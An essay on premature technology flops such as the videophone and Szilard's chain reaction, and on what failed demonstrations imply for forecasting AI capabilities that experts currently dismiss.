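# Premature technology flops and what they imply for judging dismissed AI capabilities

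## What a premature flop is

A premature flop is a technology that fails when its makers first offer it to the public and succeeds years or decades later, once the things it depends on have matured. These cases are hard for forecasters because a premature failure can look the same as a lasting one while it is happening. The videophone, a telephone that lets callers see each other, failed for long enough that several people published confident explanations of its failure before it succeeded.

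### The videophone

On April 9, 1930, reporters in a booth at AT&T's New York headquarters saw and talked with a person in another booth at Bell Laboratories, the company's research arm. According to *The Picturephone System* (1971), a foreword in AT&T's own technical journal, this was the first public demonstration of two-way video telephony. In *When Media Are New* (2010), a history of how people take up or reject new media, Carey and Elton note that the German post office opened a public video telephone service in four cities in the mid-1930s, probably the first of its kind.

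AT&T began selling video calls in 1964, from public booths in New York, Chicago and Washington. Frederic Schwarz recounts the commercial history in *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, published in *Invention & Technology*. Three minutes in a booth cost $16 to $27, and few people paid. In 1970 the company introduced an improved Picturephone for offices and homes. It needed three pairs of wires where an ordinary telephone needs one, plus an amplifier every mile, and the picture took up about 300 times as much transmission capacity as the sound. The picture was black and white and about five inches square. AT&T forecast 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. A year after the launch in Pittsburgh, the city had 33 sets. The company stopped marketing the Picturephone nationally in 1973.

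AT&T tried again in 1992 with the VideoPhone 2500, a $1,499 color set that worked over a standard phone line. It showed at most ten frames a second, compared with about thirty for broadcast television, and only two when the user chose the sharpest picture. These figures come from *The Videophone* (Ackerman, Chen and colleagues, 1992), a technology assessment that appeared just before the set was due to go on sale. AT&T withdrew this set too, in 1995.

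Price was one obvious explanation for the Picturephone's failure. In 1970 a lease was $160 a month, or about $970 in 2015 money, according to *And now this* (2015) by Hochheiser, AT&T's corporate historian. Hochheiser also notes that a Picturephone is useless until the people its owner wants to call have one too. But the explanation that lasted was that people didn't like video calls. Ackerman and colleagues reported that in AT&T's own tests, users let the videophone ring eleven times on average while they fixed their hair and straightened their desks. Hochheiser calls "general dislike" the most damning of the causes. Noll went further in *Anatomy of a failure* (1992), arguing that the reasons "had little to do with either technology or cost". On this account, seeing the other person's face added little to a telephone call and, for some users, made it worse. Schwarz, writing after another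 videophone flopped in 2000, agreed that nobody had really needed it.

Kraut and Fish (1995), in *Prospects for video telephony*, replied that Noll had overstated the case. They wrote that compression methods, costs, technical standards and data networks were all improving, and that people in recent field trials had kept using their videophones. They expected home users to make mostly routine social calls, which was a good forecast, though this took about fifteen years to become clear.

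In 2010 the evidence still seemed to support Noll. Looking back on four decades of trials, Carey and Elton concluded that companies would have little appetite for video in most meetings, however cheap or good the equipment became. They also judged videophones to be of very low importance for general communication. That same year, Apple introduced FaceTime, which put video calling on the iPhone. Uenuma (2020), in *The Long History of Video Chats*, traces video calling from the first webcams of the 1990s, through Skype on computers in the early 2000s, to smartphones with built-in cameras. After the pandemic closed offices, Zoom said it had added 100 million meeting participants in the first three weeks of April 2020.

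By 2025, video calling had clearly caught on. *How we communicate* (2026), from Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, reports a survey in which 61% of adults had made a video call through an app in the six months to June 2025. Among people aged 75 and over, the figure was 32%. Only 12% of adults had used a landline.

Noll was partly right. In the same survey, 98% of adults had used a mobile phone for calls, so video has supplemented the ordinary telephone call rather than replaced it. People still do not want a picture on every call, as AT&T had imagined, but they turned out to want the option of video on a device they already carried.

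### Flops, revivals and the parts in between

A flop is a serious public attempt at a technology that failed to do its job or find users. "Serious" excludes sketches and rumors, such as the videophones cartoonists drew in the 1870s, from which nobody learned anything about demand. A revival is a later success at the same job, whether by the same people with the same design or by others. Other companies revived the videophone when Skype, Apple and Zoom let distant people see each other while they talked, which the Picturephone had failed to do.

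Only hindsight can show that a flop was premature. An observer in 1973 could see that a technology had flopped, but whether the flop was premature depended on events that had not happened yet.

A complement is something outside a technology that it needs in order to work, such as cheap screens, data or fast chips. For the videophone, Ackerman and colleagues named telephone lines first. By their figures, an ordinary copper line could carry at most 56 kilobits a second, while broadcast-quality video needed 10 megabits, about 180 times as much. Other users are also a complement, which is Hochheiser's chicken-and-egg problem. A technology that needs many complements has more ways to fail, and Wymbs and Schnaars (2004), in *On the persistence of lackluster demand*, conclude from the videophone that innovations involving complex systems face more hurdles than ones that stand alone.

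A bottleneck is the missing or weak part that is holding a technology back at a given time. Fixing one bottleneck can expose another, as happened with video calls. In the early 1990s engineers agreed on common standards for video equipment, and telephone companies rolled out ISDN, a digital network that ran over existing copper lines. These were expected to solve the problems of incompatible equipment and expensive transmission, but Carey and Elton found that they made little difference. By the mid-2000s a webcam cost $50 to $100 and the call itself was often free, but both people had to be at a computer, online, running the same program. Some mobile phones in Japan had offered video calls since 2001, but the calls drained the battery, and it was hard to hold the microphone near the mouth and the camera far enough from the face.

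Picture quality alone is also a poor explanation for why early videophones failed. Gwern Branwen's essay *Timing Technology* recalls people seriously saying that nobody would want to put on makeup before a call, and answers that the old videophones "simply weren't good enough". That is fair about the system as a whole but not about the picture, since Carey and Elton report that the webcam systems of the mid-2000s had markedly worse pictures and sound than the Picturephone of 1970. By then, however, the network, the price and the number of reachable people had all become much better.

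### Three kinds of failure

Flops have at least three causes, and each calls for a different forecast. An impossible technology cannot be made to work, so it will never come back. An inadequate one works, but too badly or at too high a price, and it may return as soon as somebody improves the weak part. An unwanted one works at a fair price, but people have no use for it, so it will come back only if their wants change.

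Failures caused by an unworkable idea, bad timing or poor execution look alike from outside. In each case, a product launches, attracts few users or none, and is withdrawn. Records that might help distinguish the causes are scarce, partly because, as Carey and Elton remark, the people responsible for a failure often try to hide the evidence. Carey and Elton add that even with good records, it has often been hard to tell which cause was to blame.

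Informed people put the videophone in all three classes, some of them in the same year. Most of the fifteen computing and telecommunications specialists who answered a 1992 survey by Ackerman and colleagues saw little hope of a much better picture until fiber-optic cable replaced copper. Experts cited in the assessment said compression was almost "maxed out", which amounts to saying that a good videophone was impossible on the existing lines. The assessment's own conclusion was that picture quality and price might be the most critical issues, which puts the failure under inadequate. Noll said the videophone was unwanted.

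The compression experts were too pessimistic. In 2010, Carey and Elton described 25 years of highly impressive progress in codecs, the devices that compress and restore the signal. Fifteen replies to an emailed questionnaire are weak evidence of what a whole field believed, but the error is understandable, because specialists know the current method's limits very well and can easily mistake them for the limits of the task.

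Cutting a product's price to see whether people buy it can mislead as a test of whether the product was inadequate or unwanted, as the videophone shows. A 1992 Yankee Group market survey, cited by Ackerman and colleagues, found that 34% of Americans were interested in owning a videophone, but not for more than $225. The going price was about $1,500. Stated interest is weak evidence, but the survey suggested that a third of the country would buy a videophone at about a seventh of the price. The price later fell well below $225, yet general use stayed low for years. An observer in 2006 would have concluded that people did not want videophones. That conclusion would have been wrong, because videophones had also been inconvenient, which no price cut could fix.

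A technology that flops in the market at large can still succeed with the people who need it most, because they put up with its faults. The Picturephone flopped in the 1970s, but it succeeded in Phoenix, Arizona, where AT&T and a federal agency tried it in the criminal justice system. It linked the courts, the jail, the probation officers and the public defender, and the line between the jail annex and the public defender's office was the busiest. When the trial ended, the city was eager to keep the system and pay for it out of its own budget. AT&T declined because one niche could not support an affordable service.

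### Dismissed capabilities

The same confusion arises when an AI system fails at something dangerous. A dismissed capability is something AI might do that informed people judge unworkable because present attempts fail. For example, people might dismiss an AI's ability to run a long project alone, find an unknown flaw in a piece of software, or coach a beginner through laboratory work after seeing it try and fail. The term doesn't cover a capability ruled out because it would break a law of physics, since that judgment rests on the physics and a failed demonstration adds little to it.

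Such a failure may have any of the three causes. The task may be beyond any system of this kind. The system may do the task, but too rarely or too expensively to be useful. Or it may do the task well enough but give a would-be attacker nothing beyond what a web search provides. One poor test result is compatible with all three causes, which lead to quite different predictions for next year.

When a product flops, mistaking one cause for another costs money. Jon Gertner, a historian of Bell Labs, told Uenuma that for an innovator "being early is pretty close to being wrong", and Branwen's essay gives many examples. The investors in Pets.com were right that Americans would buy pet food online, but their shares still went to roughly zero because investors have to be right about the timing as well as the idea. Still, they can lose only what they invested, and someone who wrongly dismisses the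 idea only misses a profit.

A forecaster concerned with safety, by contrast, doesn't need the exact year, only a warning early enough to act on. Wrongly dismissing a capability is much harder to repair than warning too early, since it may leave no time to prepare. A capability can also return after its original developers give up, as videophones did through companies that had no part in the Picturephone, and a dangerous one would be just as dangerous then. Customers could wait until video calls plainly worked before using them, but the first plain proof that a dangerous capability works may be somebody using it to do harm.

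Views differ on how much a failure today should reassure anyone. One view is that early failure mostly means bad timing. People often see correctly what will be possible and are wrong only about when, so a flop is weak evidence about whether the technology will eventually arrive. A sceptical view is that most failures show a real limit, and that the famous comebacks mislead because people forget the far more numerous technologies that never returned. A third view is that the answer depends on missing complements, so a forecaster should identify what is missing and watch for it instead of counting failures.

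These views disagree about how often flops return. People remember the videophone because it came back, so it cannot settle that question. The views also disagree about whether anyone could have predicted the revivals. Kraut and Fish had the right list of improvements in 1995. Carey and Elton knew the history better than almost anyone and had written that failed media sometimes succeed later, yet they missed the videophone's revival in the year it arrived. Another open question is whether AI follows the same pattern as telephones and other machines, or whether its missing parts arrive so much faster that a record measured in decades is a poor guide.

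## The view that early failure mostly means bad timing

The case for blaming timing is strongest in computing, where many ideas that people once laughed at have become ordinary products. In 1988 Stewart Brand published a book about the MIT Media Lab, which builds prototypes of new media and computing devices. Branwen reviewed the book's forecasts about three decades later in *Timing Technology* and found them "remarkably accurate". People at the lab had foreseen the effects of fast internet and pocket-sized computers. Hardly any of them got rich from being right, because they moved a few years too early or too late and others took the market.

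Branwen argues that a good idea attracts founders all the time. The first company to launch once the technology is ready may win everything, so waiting to be sure is too risky. Founders therefore start too early and keep trying until one succeeds, and people then forget the others. If this is right, we should expect a string of failures before a successful technology, so such a string does little to distinguish a good idea from a hopeless one.

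Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, goes further. Branwen quotes him saying of the ideas of the 1990s, "I think they were just early." In a series of Twitter posts, *Timing of Ideas* (2014), Andreessen wrote that most startup ideas end up working, so the question is "when" and not "if". In his view, the early failures that lead people to dismiss an idea have "the opposite predictive value" from what they think. He suggests listing the ideas that people have tried and now dismiss, as a guide to the next twenty years.

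The usual evidence pairs companies that failed in the dot-com era with later successes in the same business. Pets.com announced its closure in November 2000, but Chewy, which also sells pet food online, was worth about $30 billion by mid-2021. Webvan, a grocery delivery company, lost more than a billion dollars of its investors' money, and Instacart later built a business on grocery delivery. Griffith (2015), in *9 startup ideas that were ahead of their time*, lists what had changed in between. The share of Americans using the internet had doubled from 43% to 86%, and more than half the population had it on their phones. Delivery networks had become cheaper and better. The cost of starting a web company had fallen from millions of dollars to hundreds of thousands or less.

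Kozmo.com, one of Griffith's examples, promised same-day delivery and collapsed in the same crash as Webvan. Its co-founder then started a similar service, MaxDelivery, which grew slowly on its own profits from 2005, before the iPhone existed. By 2015 it had 130 employees and fewer than 100,000 customers. A small delivery company could therefore make money just a few years after the big ones failed, which suggests that Kozmo's ambition, as well as its timing, contributed to its failure.

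### The bandit argument

Branwen also argues that it is rational to keep trying ideas that have failed. The argument is based on the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in statistics and machine learning in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payoffs and wants to win as much as possible over many turns. A good machine may pay nothing several times in a row and a bad one may pay out early, so a gambler who abandons a machine after two losses may never find out that it was the best.

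One efficient solution is Thompson sampling, which means choosing each option as often as it is currently judged likely to be the best. If a gambler thinks one machine has a 60% chance of being the best, another 30% and a third 10%, the gambler plays them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Each result changes the estimates. If the third machine keeps losing, its share might fall to 2% and then to 0.2%, but it never reaches zero.

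So far the payoffs have been fixed. In a restless bandit, they change over time, so a machine that was bad last year may be good now. The gambler also has to estimate the chance that each machine has changed, and keep checking even the ones with terrible records. Branwen thinks technology is like this, because the parts a product needs keep improving whether or not anyone is trying to build the product.

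A made-up example shows how much the change matters. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a technology is ripe, meaning that everything it needs is good enough, and that an attempt at a ripe technology succeeds half the time. If an attempt fails, the chance that the technology was ripe falls to 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or 17.6%. Now suppose that an unripe technology has a 5% chance of ripening each year. After ten years without another attempt, the chance that it is ripe has risen to 51%, higher than before the failure.

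Branwen advises retrying at growing intervals. An investor who believed in online pizza delivery might back a new attempt two and a half years after the last failure, then wait five years, then ten, then twenty. Four attempts would cover 37 years, so the investor would waste little money on a bad idea while still giving a good one a chance eventually. The investor could also retry each time the price of computing fell tenfold. Founders already do something like this without planning to, because someone is always optimistic enough to try again, and although most of them lose, everyone else benefits when one succeeds.

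This is a good argument against ever dismissing an idea permanently. It is a much weaker argument that early failure mostly means bad timing, because that conclusion depends on how quickly ideas become workable. If the yearly chance in the example is 0.1% instead of 5%, ten years of waiting raise the estimate only from 17.6% to 18.5%. The bandit argument gives no way to estimate that yearly chance. Checking at growing intervals also suits an investor better than someone watching for a danger, for whom twenty years between checks is too long.

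### Moonshine and missiles

Experts have also dismissed technologies that turned out to be extremely dangerous. In the most famous case, Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester on September 11, 1933 that anyone who expected power from atoms was "talking moonshine". Reports of his exact words differ. In the next day's Times report, reproduced in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he dismissed anyone who looked for power in "the transformation of the atoms". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a version that applies only to "the means at present at our disposal". That narrower claim was correct, but the broader one was proved wrong within ten years.

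Rutherford had good reasons. Two colleagues had recently split lithium atoms by firing protons at them, and each split released far more energy than the proton carried. But only about one proton in a hundred million caused a split, so the machine used much more energy than it produced. Badash and colleagues found that several leading scientists agreed with Rutherford, and that in 1936 Niels Bohr said the goal seemed to get more remote as knowledge advanced. Others disagreed, including the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, who said in 1934 that charged particles such as protons looked hopeless, but that a reaction started by a neutron and releasing more neutrons would solve the problem.

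Leo Szilard, a physicist who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in the newspapers. *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968) describes how he worked out the answer while crossing a London street. If an atom that absorbs one neutron splits and releases two, each of those can split another atom, and the number of splits doubles at every step. He applied for a patent on this chain reaction in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

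Szilard then spent four years failing to make it work. The first candidate was beryllium, which looked promising only because of an error in a published measurement. He wanted £2,000 to test all 92 elements but could not raise it. After experiments on indium also failed, he wrote to the Admiralty on December 21, 1938, asking to withdraw the patent. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann obtained the results that revealed that uranium could split. Szilard heard the news in January and hurried to reinstate the patent. In March, he and a colleague detected the extra neutrons in one afternoon, and by the end of 1942 a chain reaction was running in Chicago.

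Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction is perhaps the best single case for the timing view, because the early failures misled even the person who believed in it most. His 1934 application had named uranium as a possible element. The experiments showed that beryllium and indium would not work, but Szilard took them as a reason to give up on the whole idea.

When Enrico Fermi heard about Szilard's concerns in early 1939, he answered "Nuts!" and then explained that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if it means people may die of it. Szilard remembered that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming a chain reaction would happen and taking precautions.

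Rutherford may have been more worried than his speech suggested. Backreaction cites the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford played down atomic energy because he feared a new weapon. Badash and colleagues report that around 1930 Rutherford told a senior British defence official that the experiments might one day matter to the nation's defence, though they find it hard to say whether this was more than idle talk. If Jenkin is right, the moonshine remark is weak evidence about how well experts forecast, because it was not Rutherford's real forecast.

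The other standard example is Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the Second World War. Arthur C. Clarke, in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), quotes Bush's testimony to a Senate committee on December 3, 1945. Bush said that a rocket able to carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles and hit a city was "impossible for many years", and added, "I think we can leave that out of our thinking." The difficulty was that an atomic bomb weighed about five tons. A rocket that could carry one between continents would therefore weigh about 200 tons, while the German V-2, the largest rocket of the war, weighed 14.

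According to Clarke, the Pentagon virtually abandoned long-range rockets for almost five years, while the Soviet Union built the 200-ton rocket. Hydrogen bombs then made warheads five times lighter and several hundred times more powerful. The US Air Force declared its first intercontinental missile operational in September 1959, almost fourteen years after the testimony, so "many years" was a fair forecast. The advice to stop thinking about it was bad, because building such a weapon, or a defence against it, takes years of preparation.

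Clarke divides mistaken dismissals into two classes. One is the failure of nerve, in which an expert has all the relevant facts but cannot accept what they imply. Clarke puts Bush in this class. Another example is J. W. Campbell, an astronomer who calculated in 1941 that a return trip to the Moon would need a million tons of rocket for each pound of payload. The right figure was about one ton. Campbell's mathematics was correct, but he had assumed a wasteful route and such slow acceleration that the rocket would burn most of its fuel working against gravity.

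In a failure of imagination, Clarke writes, the expert reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for important ones that nobody has discovered yet. Clarke puts Rutherford in this category because he didn't allow for a reaction that releases more energy than it takes to start. A forecaster can catch a failure of nerve by checking the assumptions, as any reader of the rocket literature could have done with Campbell's. But nobody can check undiscovered facts, so the only protection against a failure of imagination is to reserve some probability for them.

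### What AI cannot do yet

On this view, an AI system's present failures are weak evidence of what later systems will do. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, supports this with old forecasts. In 2013 the researchers Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over, assuming that programmers would have to write rules for every situation. Machine learning soon made that assumption obsolete. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and could not do. His table did not mention answering questions, programming or mathematics. Economists then began describing AI as a prediction machine, shortly before it became known for generating text and images.

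Erdil instead asks how hard a task is in principle, using the human brain as proof that a machine of a certain size can do it. Erdil estimates that developers already had enough computing power to match a brain, and enough data for most tasks, but lacked an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10^45 computing operations, and AI developers had used perhaps 10^30. That leaves fifteen tenfold increases. Erdil treats each as equally likely to be the one that succeeds and expects three by 2030, which gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by then. Halving this for doubts about the model gives 10%, though Erdil thinks the real figure is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

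The equal spread is a guess, and starting from Erdil's lower estimate of 10^26 operations gives 16% instead of 20%. But the argument produces a probability and a date, which makes it more useful than a prediction that something will happen one day. Erdil also accepts that extending past trends is often the better method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. This limit is sensible, because forecasters have very little to measure until a system succeeds at least occasionally, such as one time in ten.

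People who warn of catastrophe from AI put more weight on the uncertainty about dates. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, points out that when Szilard warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have said that the first bomb was six years away. On this argument, not knowing when something will arrive is different from knowing that it is far away. The same page gives some evidence that forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July.

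### Remembered successes and open-ended dates

Nearly all of these cases come from people who already knew the outcome. Writers retell the moonshine speech because Rutherford turned out to be wrong, and they have no reason to retell the many occasions when an expert called something hopeless and was right. Branwen concedes much of this and blames survivorship bias, saying that people remember the winners, whose success comes to look inevitable, while the failures "vanish from memory". Branwen uses this to explain why people forget a winner's failed predecessors, but it applies equally to ideas that never had a winner.

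Some early hopes for atomic energy have never been fulfilled. Badash and colleagues quote an American chemist, Henry Carrington Bolton, who wondered in 1900 whether discs of radium would soon light bicycles. A few years later the press was claiming that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world. The energy was there, but more than a century later nobody drives a radium car. A defender of the timing view could reply that nuclear power stations fulfilled the hope in another form, but by that standard almost any forecast will come true if described loosely enough.

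Leaving out the date has a similar effect. Clarke's rule is that anything theoretically possible will be achieved "if it is desired greatly enough", so if something never appears, one can say that people did not want it enough. Andreessen's claim covers ideas from "qualified founders", so one can dismiss a counterexample by saying its founder was not qualified. Griffith ended the 2015 list with Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles that Google had just stopped selling, and called it "just a little ahead of its time", which no event that year could have disproved.

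Clarke sometimes gave dates, with mixed results. In an essay written around 1970, Clarke described what life might be like in 2001, without claiming to know which parts would happen. Within ten years, homes would have a screen, camera and keyboard for exchanging pictures and text with anyone. This did happen, but it took much longer. Machines of superhuman intelligence would "probably" arrive by 2001. Clarke also suggested that within a few decades people could breed an intelligent servant animal, perhaps from the chimpanzee, which nobody has done. Whether a reader thinks Clarke was early or fanciful will depend on which of these predictions they remember.

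To show that early failure *mostly* means bad timing, someone would have to list flops in advance and count how many later succeeded. Branwen does not count the Media Lab's misses. Andreessen says most ideas turn out to work if one follows startups for several decades, but he gives no figures.

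## The view that most failures show a real limit

Sceptics reply that a technology usually fails because something is wrong with it, and that most failed technologies stay failed.

### What a list of comebacks can show

Survivorship bias, the habit of counting remembered successes and not forgotten failures, can hide a very low revival rate. Suppose 100 technologies flop and 10 later return. If a writer picks eight of those 10 as examples, every flop readers see will have returned, though the true rate is one in ten. The writer could have produced the same list if 10 flops out of 12 had returned, or 10 out of 1,000. The list shows that revivals happen but not how often, because it omits the flops that never returned.

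Eight revivals from a writer who went looking for them are no evidence about the rate of revival. Eight revivals in a random draw would be. If ten of the 100 names were revivals, a random draw of eight would include 0.8 revivals on average and none 42% of the time. The chance that all eight would be revivals is about one in four billion, so that result would be overwhelming evidence that the rate is higher than one in ten.

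The sceptics' lists have the same defect, since anyone who looks for dead technologies will find eight of those too. They also count as dead some technologies that may still return. Someone counting in 1995 would have included the videophone. If 2% of the remaining flops returned each year, 18% would have come back after ten years and 55% after forty, so a revival rate means little without the length of time it covers.

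### The counts that exist

Every year since 1995, the research firm Gartner has published a chart of new technologies whose outcomes were not yet known. The chart, called the Hype Cycle, places them on a curve that rises to a peak of inflated expectations, falls into a trough of disillusionment and then climbs to steady use. The curve reflects the timing view, because every technology that falls into the trough is supposed to climb out.

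The venture capitalist Michael Mullany could find no one who had checked Gartner's old Hype Cycle charts against events, so he reviewed twenty years of them in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016). His firm, Icon Ventures, says the predictions held up "not that well". The 1995 chart included object-oriented programming, a way of organising code that is now commonplace, and emergent computing, which has vanished from public view. It also included speech recognition, which looked nearly ready but took decades longer. The technology critic David Gerard quotes a passage concluding that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle" and attributing the impression that it does to survivorship bias. But Gartner picks technologies because they are attracting attention, not because they have failed, so even a perfect scoring of its charts would show how often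 hyped technologies succeed, not how often flops revive.

*MIT Technology Review* has named ten "breakthrough technologies" a year since 2001. Duarte and Zhang urged the magazine to study the ones that failed in *techno-optimism and the flop* (2025). Their examples include phones with 3-D displays, chosen in 2010, and a treatment that was supposed to heal open wounds instantly, chosen in 2007. In January 2026 the magazine ran an editorial on why some of its breakthroughs flopped. MIT's *Flipping Flops* traces the editorial to a course that Fábio Duarte and James Scott taught at MIT.

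Duarte and Zhang name flops without counting them, and one of their cases shows why counting is hard. Project Loon, chosen in 2015, was Google's plan to bring the internet to remote places. Google shut it down in 2021, but Starlink now does the same job with satellites. Whether Loon counts as dead or revived therefore depends on whether we count designs or the jobs they were meant to do. For a dangerous capability, the job is what matters, and counting jobs gives a higher revival rate.

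The most careful count covers military technology. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored only the forecasts in their own fields, from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as having arrived if anyone in the world had a fully tested prototype, a product on sale or a system in use. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communications averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

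That looks far better than the result of an earlier study by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti cite. It found that only 14% of technology forecasts looking eleven or more years ahead came true. Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as right only if the event happened within 30% of the predicted interval, so a technology due in 20 years had to arrive between year 14 and year 26. If it worked but came ten years late, it counted as a failed forecast. A low score can therefore mean that forecasters are bad at dates, as the timing view says, rather than that the technologies don't work.

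Kott and Perconti's score also leaves out the error that matters most here, because they did not count technologies that arrived without being forecast. They warn that missing one could expose a country to "a catastrophic surprise". Measuring how often dismissals go wrong would require a list of things that experts had ruled out. The 81 forecasts include at least two such dismissals. One of the five works predicted that no vehicles or aircraft would carry laser weapons or electromagnetic guns by 2020, while the novel put both on aircraft. Kott and Perconti also describe a study of mental health care that comes closer to such a list. In 1981 its participants predicted that nine developments would happen and that nine would not, and 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right by 2011. But 18 predictions in one field are too few to give a general rate.

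None of these studies starts from a list of flops and counts how many later succeeded. Nobody seems to have published one that does, so any revival rate people quote, high or low, is a guess.

### Technologies that have not come back

Individual cases can at least show why a technology fails. The rocket pack, a rocket strapped to a person's back, is limited by physics. According to Evans, in *Not even wrong*, sixty years of work have extended its flights to about 30 seconds. A longer flight needs more fuel, which adds weight, which requires still more fuel. Evans concludes that refinement will not fix this and that rocket packs need some quite different technology.

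Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it used several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over land. The United States had banned civil supersonic flight over its territory in 1973. In January 2025 an American company, Boom Supersonic, flew a small test aircraft faster than sound, and that June the president ordered regulators to lift the ban. No airline has flown passengers faster than sound since Concorde retired. The law may now be a smaller obstacle than building an engine and an airliner that make money at fares enough people will pay.

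3-D television also worked, at a price many households could afford. Manufacturers began promoting it in 2010, and the last two big ones, LG and Sony, dropped it in 2017. Viewers had to wear special glasses, there was little to watch, and most people didn't think the effect was worth the trouble. Glasses-free screens exist, but they work best for one person sitting in the right place, so they suit computer monitors better than family televisions.

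A sceptic can be very confident about the rocket pack, because the argument against it does not depend on how past attempts went. Supersonic flight and 3-D television are closer to the videophone in 1995. Supersonic flight still needs costs to fall. 3-D television still needs either a more convenient screen or people who want it, and nobody can tell which from the sales figures.

### The first-step fallacy

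Sceptics also argue that partial success is weaker evidence than it looks. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI research in the 1960s, made this argument in a 2012 paper, *A History of First Step Fallacies*. The first-step fallacy, a name that came from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, is to assume that an early success lies on a path to the final goal and that more of the same will get there. It is like assuming that a person can reach the sky by climbing a hill because each step brings them nearer.

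Chess is a good example. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, reports that some early AI researchers expected chess to reveal the core of human intelligence. One of them, Herbert Simon, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, so Simon was right about the task but his date was thirty years too early, much as the timing view would suggest. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so the hope that mastering chess would lead to general intelligence failed in the way Dreyfus described.

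Muehlhauser calls Dreyfus's critique the most substantive of those early years and guesses that he would have found it persuasive at the time. It was a good argument against the programs of the day, but it applies less widely than people sometimes assume. Early success doesn't show whether an approach will eventually reach the goal, and it has no bearing on other approaches. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". The government then cancelled all its funding for machine translation. The committee was right about the immediate prospect, but computers now translate such text routinely, using methods that have little in common with those of 1966.

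Evans suggests a more useful test, which is whether anyone knows what to do next. Saying that something doesn't work today is worthless, and so is answering that everything failed once. The Wright brothers' first aircraft looked like a toy, but they could see how to improve it, whereas the makers of rocket packs can't see how to improve theirs. The test works well when the next steps are visible. It would have failed for nuclear energy in 1937, when Szilard had run out of promising elements and progress depended on a discovery that nobody had yet made.

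### Hype and slow adoption

Jeffrey Funk, who writes about technology bubbles, explains in *What's Behind Technological Hype?* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2019) that forecasts lean towards optimism because venture capitalists, consultants, university press offices and technology websites all gain when people believe a breakthrough is near. By 2019, the US government had spent more than $30 billion on nuclear fusion research, and no one had generated electricity from fusion. In 2001, the National Science Foundation forecast a $1 trillion nanotechnology market by 2015, but in 2019 the market for graphene and carbon nanotubes, the two most hyped nanomaterials, was far below $5 billion.

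Funk wants decision-makers to ask whether customers already use a technology and like it, whether it beats what it would replace on cost and value, and whether its cost or performance is measurably improving. The hyperloop is a plan to send passenger pods through tubes with most of the air pumped out. It does badly on the second question because it adds the expense of a tube to magnetically levitated trains, which had already failed to catch on.

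But Funk's own record shows how sceptics go wrong. The same article lists electric cars among the overhyped technologies because Tesla was losing money and few people were buying them. According to the International Energy Agency, more than one in five new cars sold worldwide in 2024 was electric or a plug-in hybrid. Funk had noted that battery costs were falling rapidly, so he would have reached the right answer if he had put more weight on his third question than on current sales.

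With the economist Gary Smith, Funk has made a similar case about AI. Mind Matters' *Failed Prophecies of the Big “AI Takeover” Come at a Cost* summarises their 2021 article, in which the main exhibit is Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and then moved into medicine. The consultancy McKinsey predicted that it would make nurses 30 to 50 percent more productive. IBM later withdrew it from drug discovery. In June 2026 Funk returned to the theme in Mind Matters' *AI and the extraordinary claims made without extraordinary evidence* (2026), citing a survey in which two-thirds of staff below management said AI saved them less than two hours a week or nothing. More than 40% of executives said it saved them over eight hours. (The publisher of both pieces holds that humans are exceptional, so it is hardly neutral about machine intelligence.)

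The survey is decent evidence that executives overrate how much AI helps their staff, but we can't infer much from it about what AI can do, since an assistant that saves an office worker no time might still find a flaw in a piece of software. Smith (2026) expects "a frightful crash" when the AI bubble bursts, but he compares AI with railways, cars and the internet, which he calls great inventions with long-term benefits. Trains kept running after railway investors lost fortunes, so by Smith's own comparison, a crash would be weak evidence about the limits of the technology.

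Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different claim from the sceptics they are often grouped with. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argued for seeing AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, rather than as a separate species or a potential superintelligence. They call such technologies "normal" even though they transformed the world. After many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing that summer, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers won over by the disappointment might have misunderstood the thesis, since a weak product launch was never supposed to be evidence for it.

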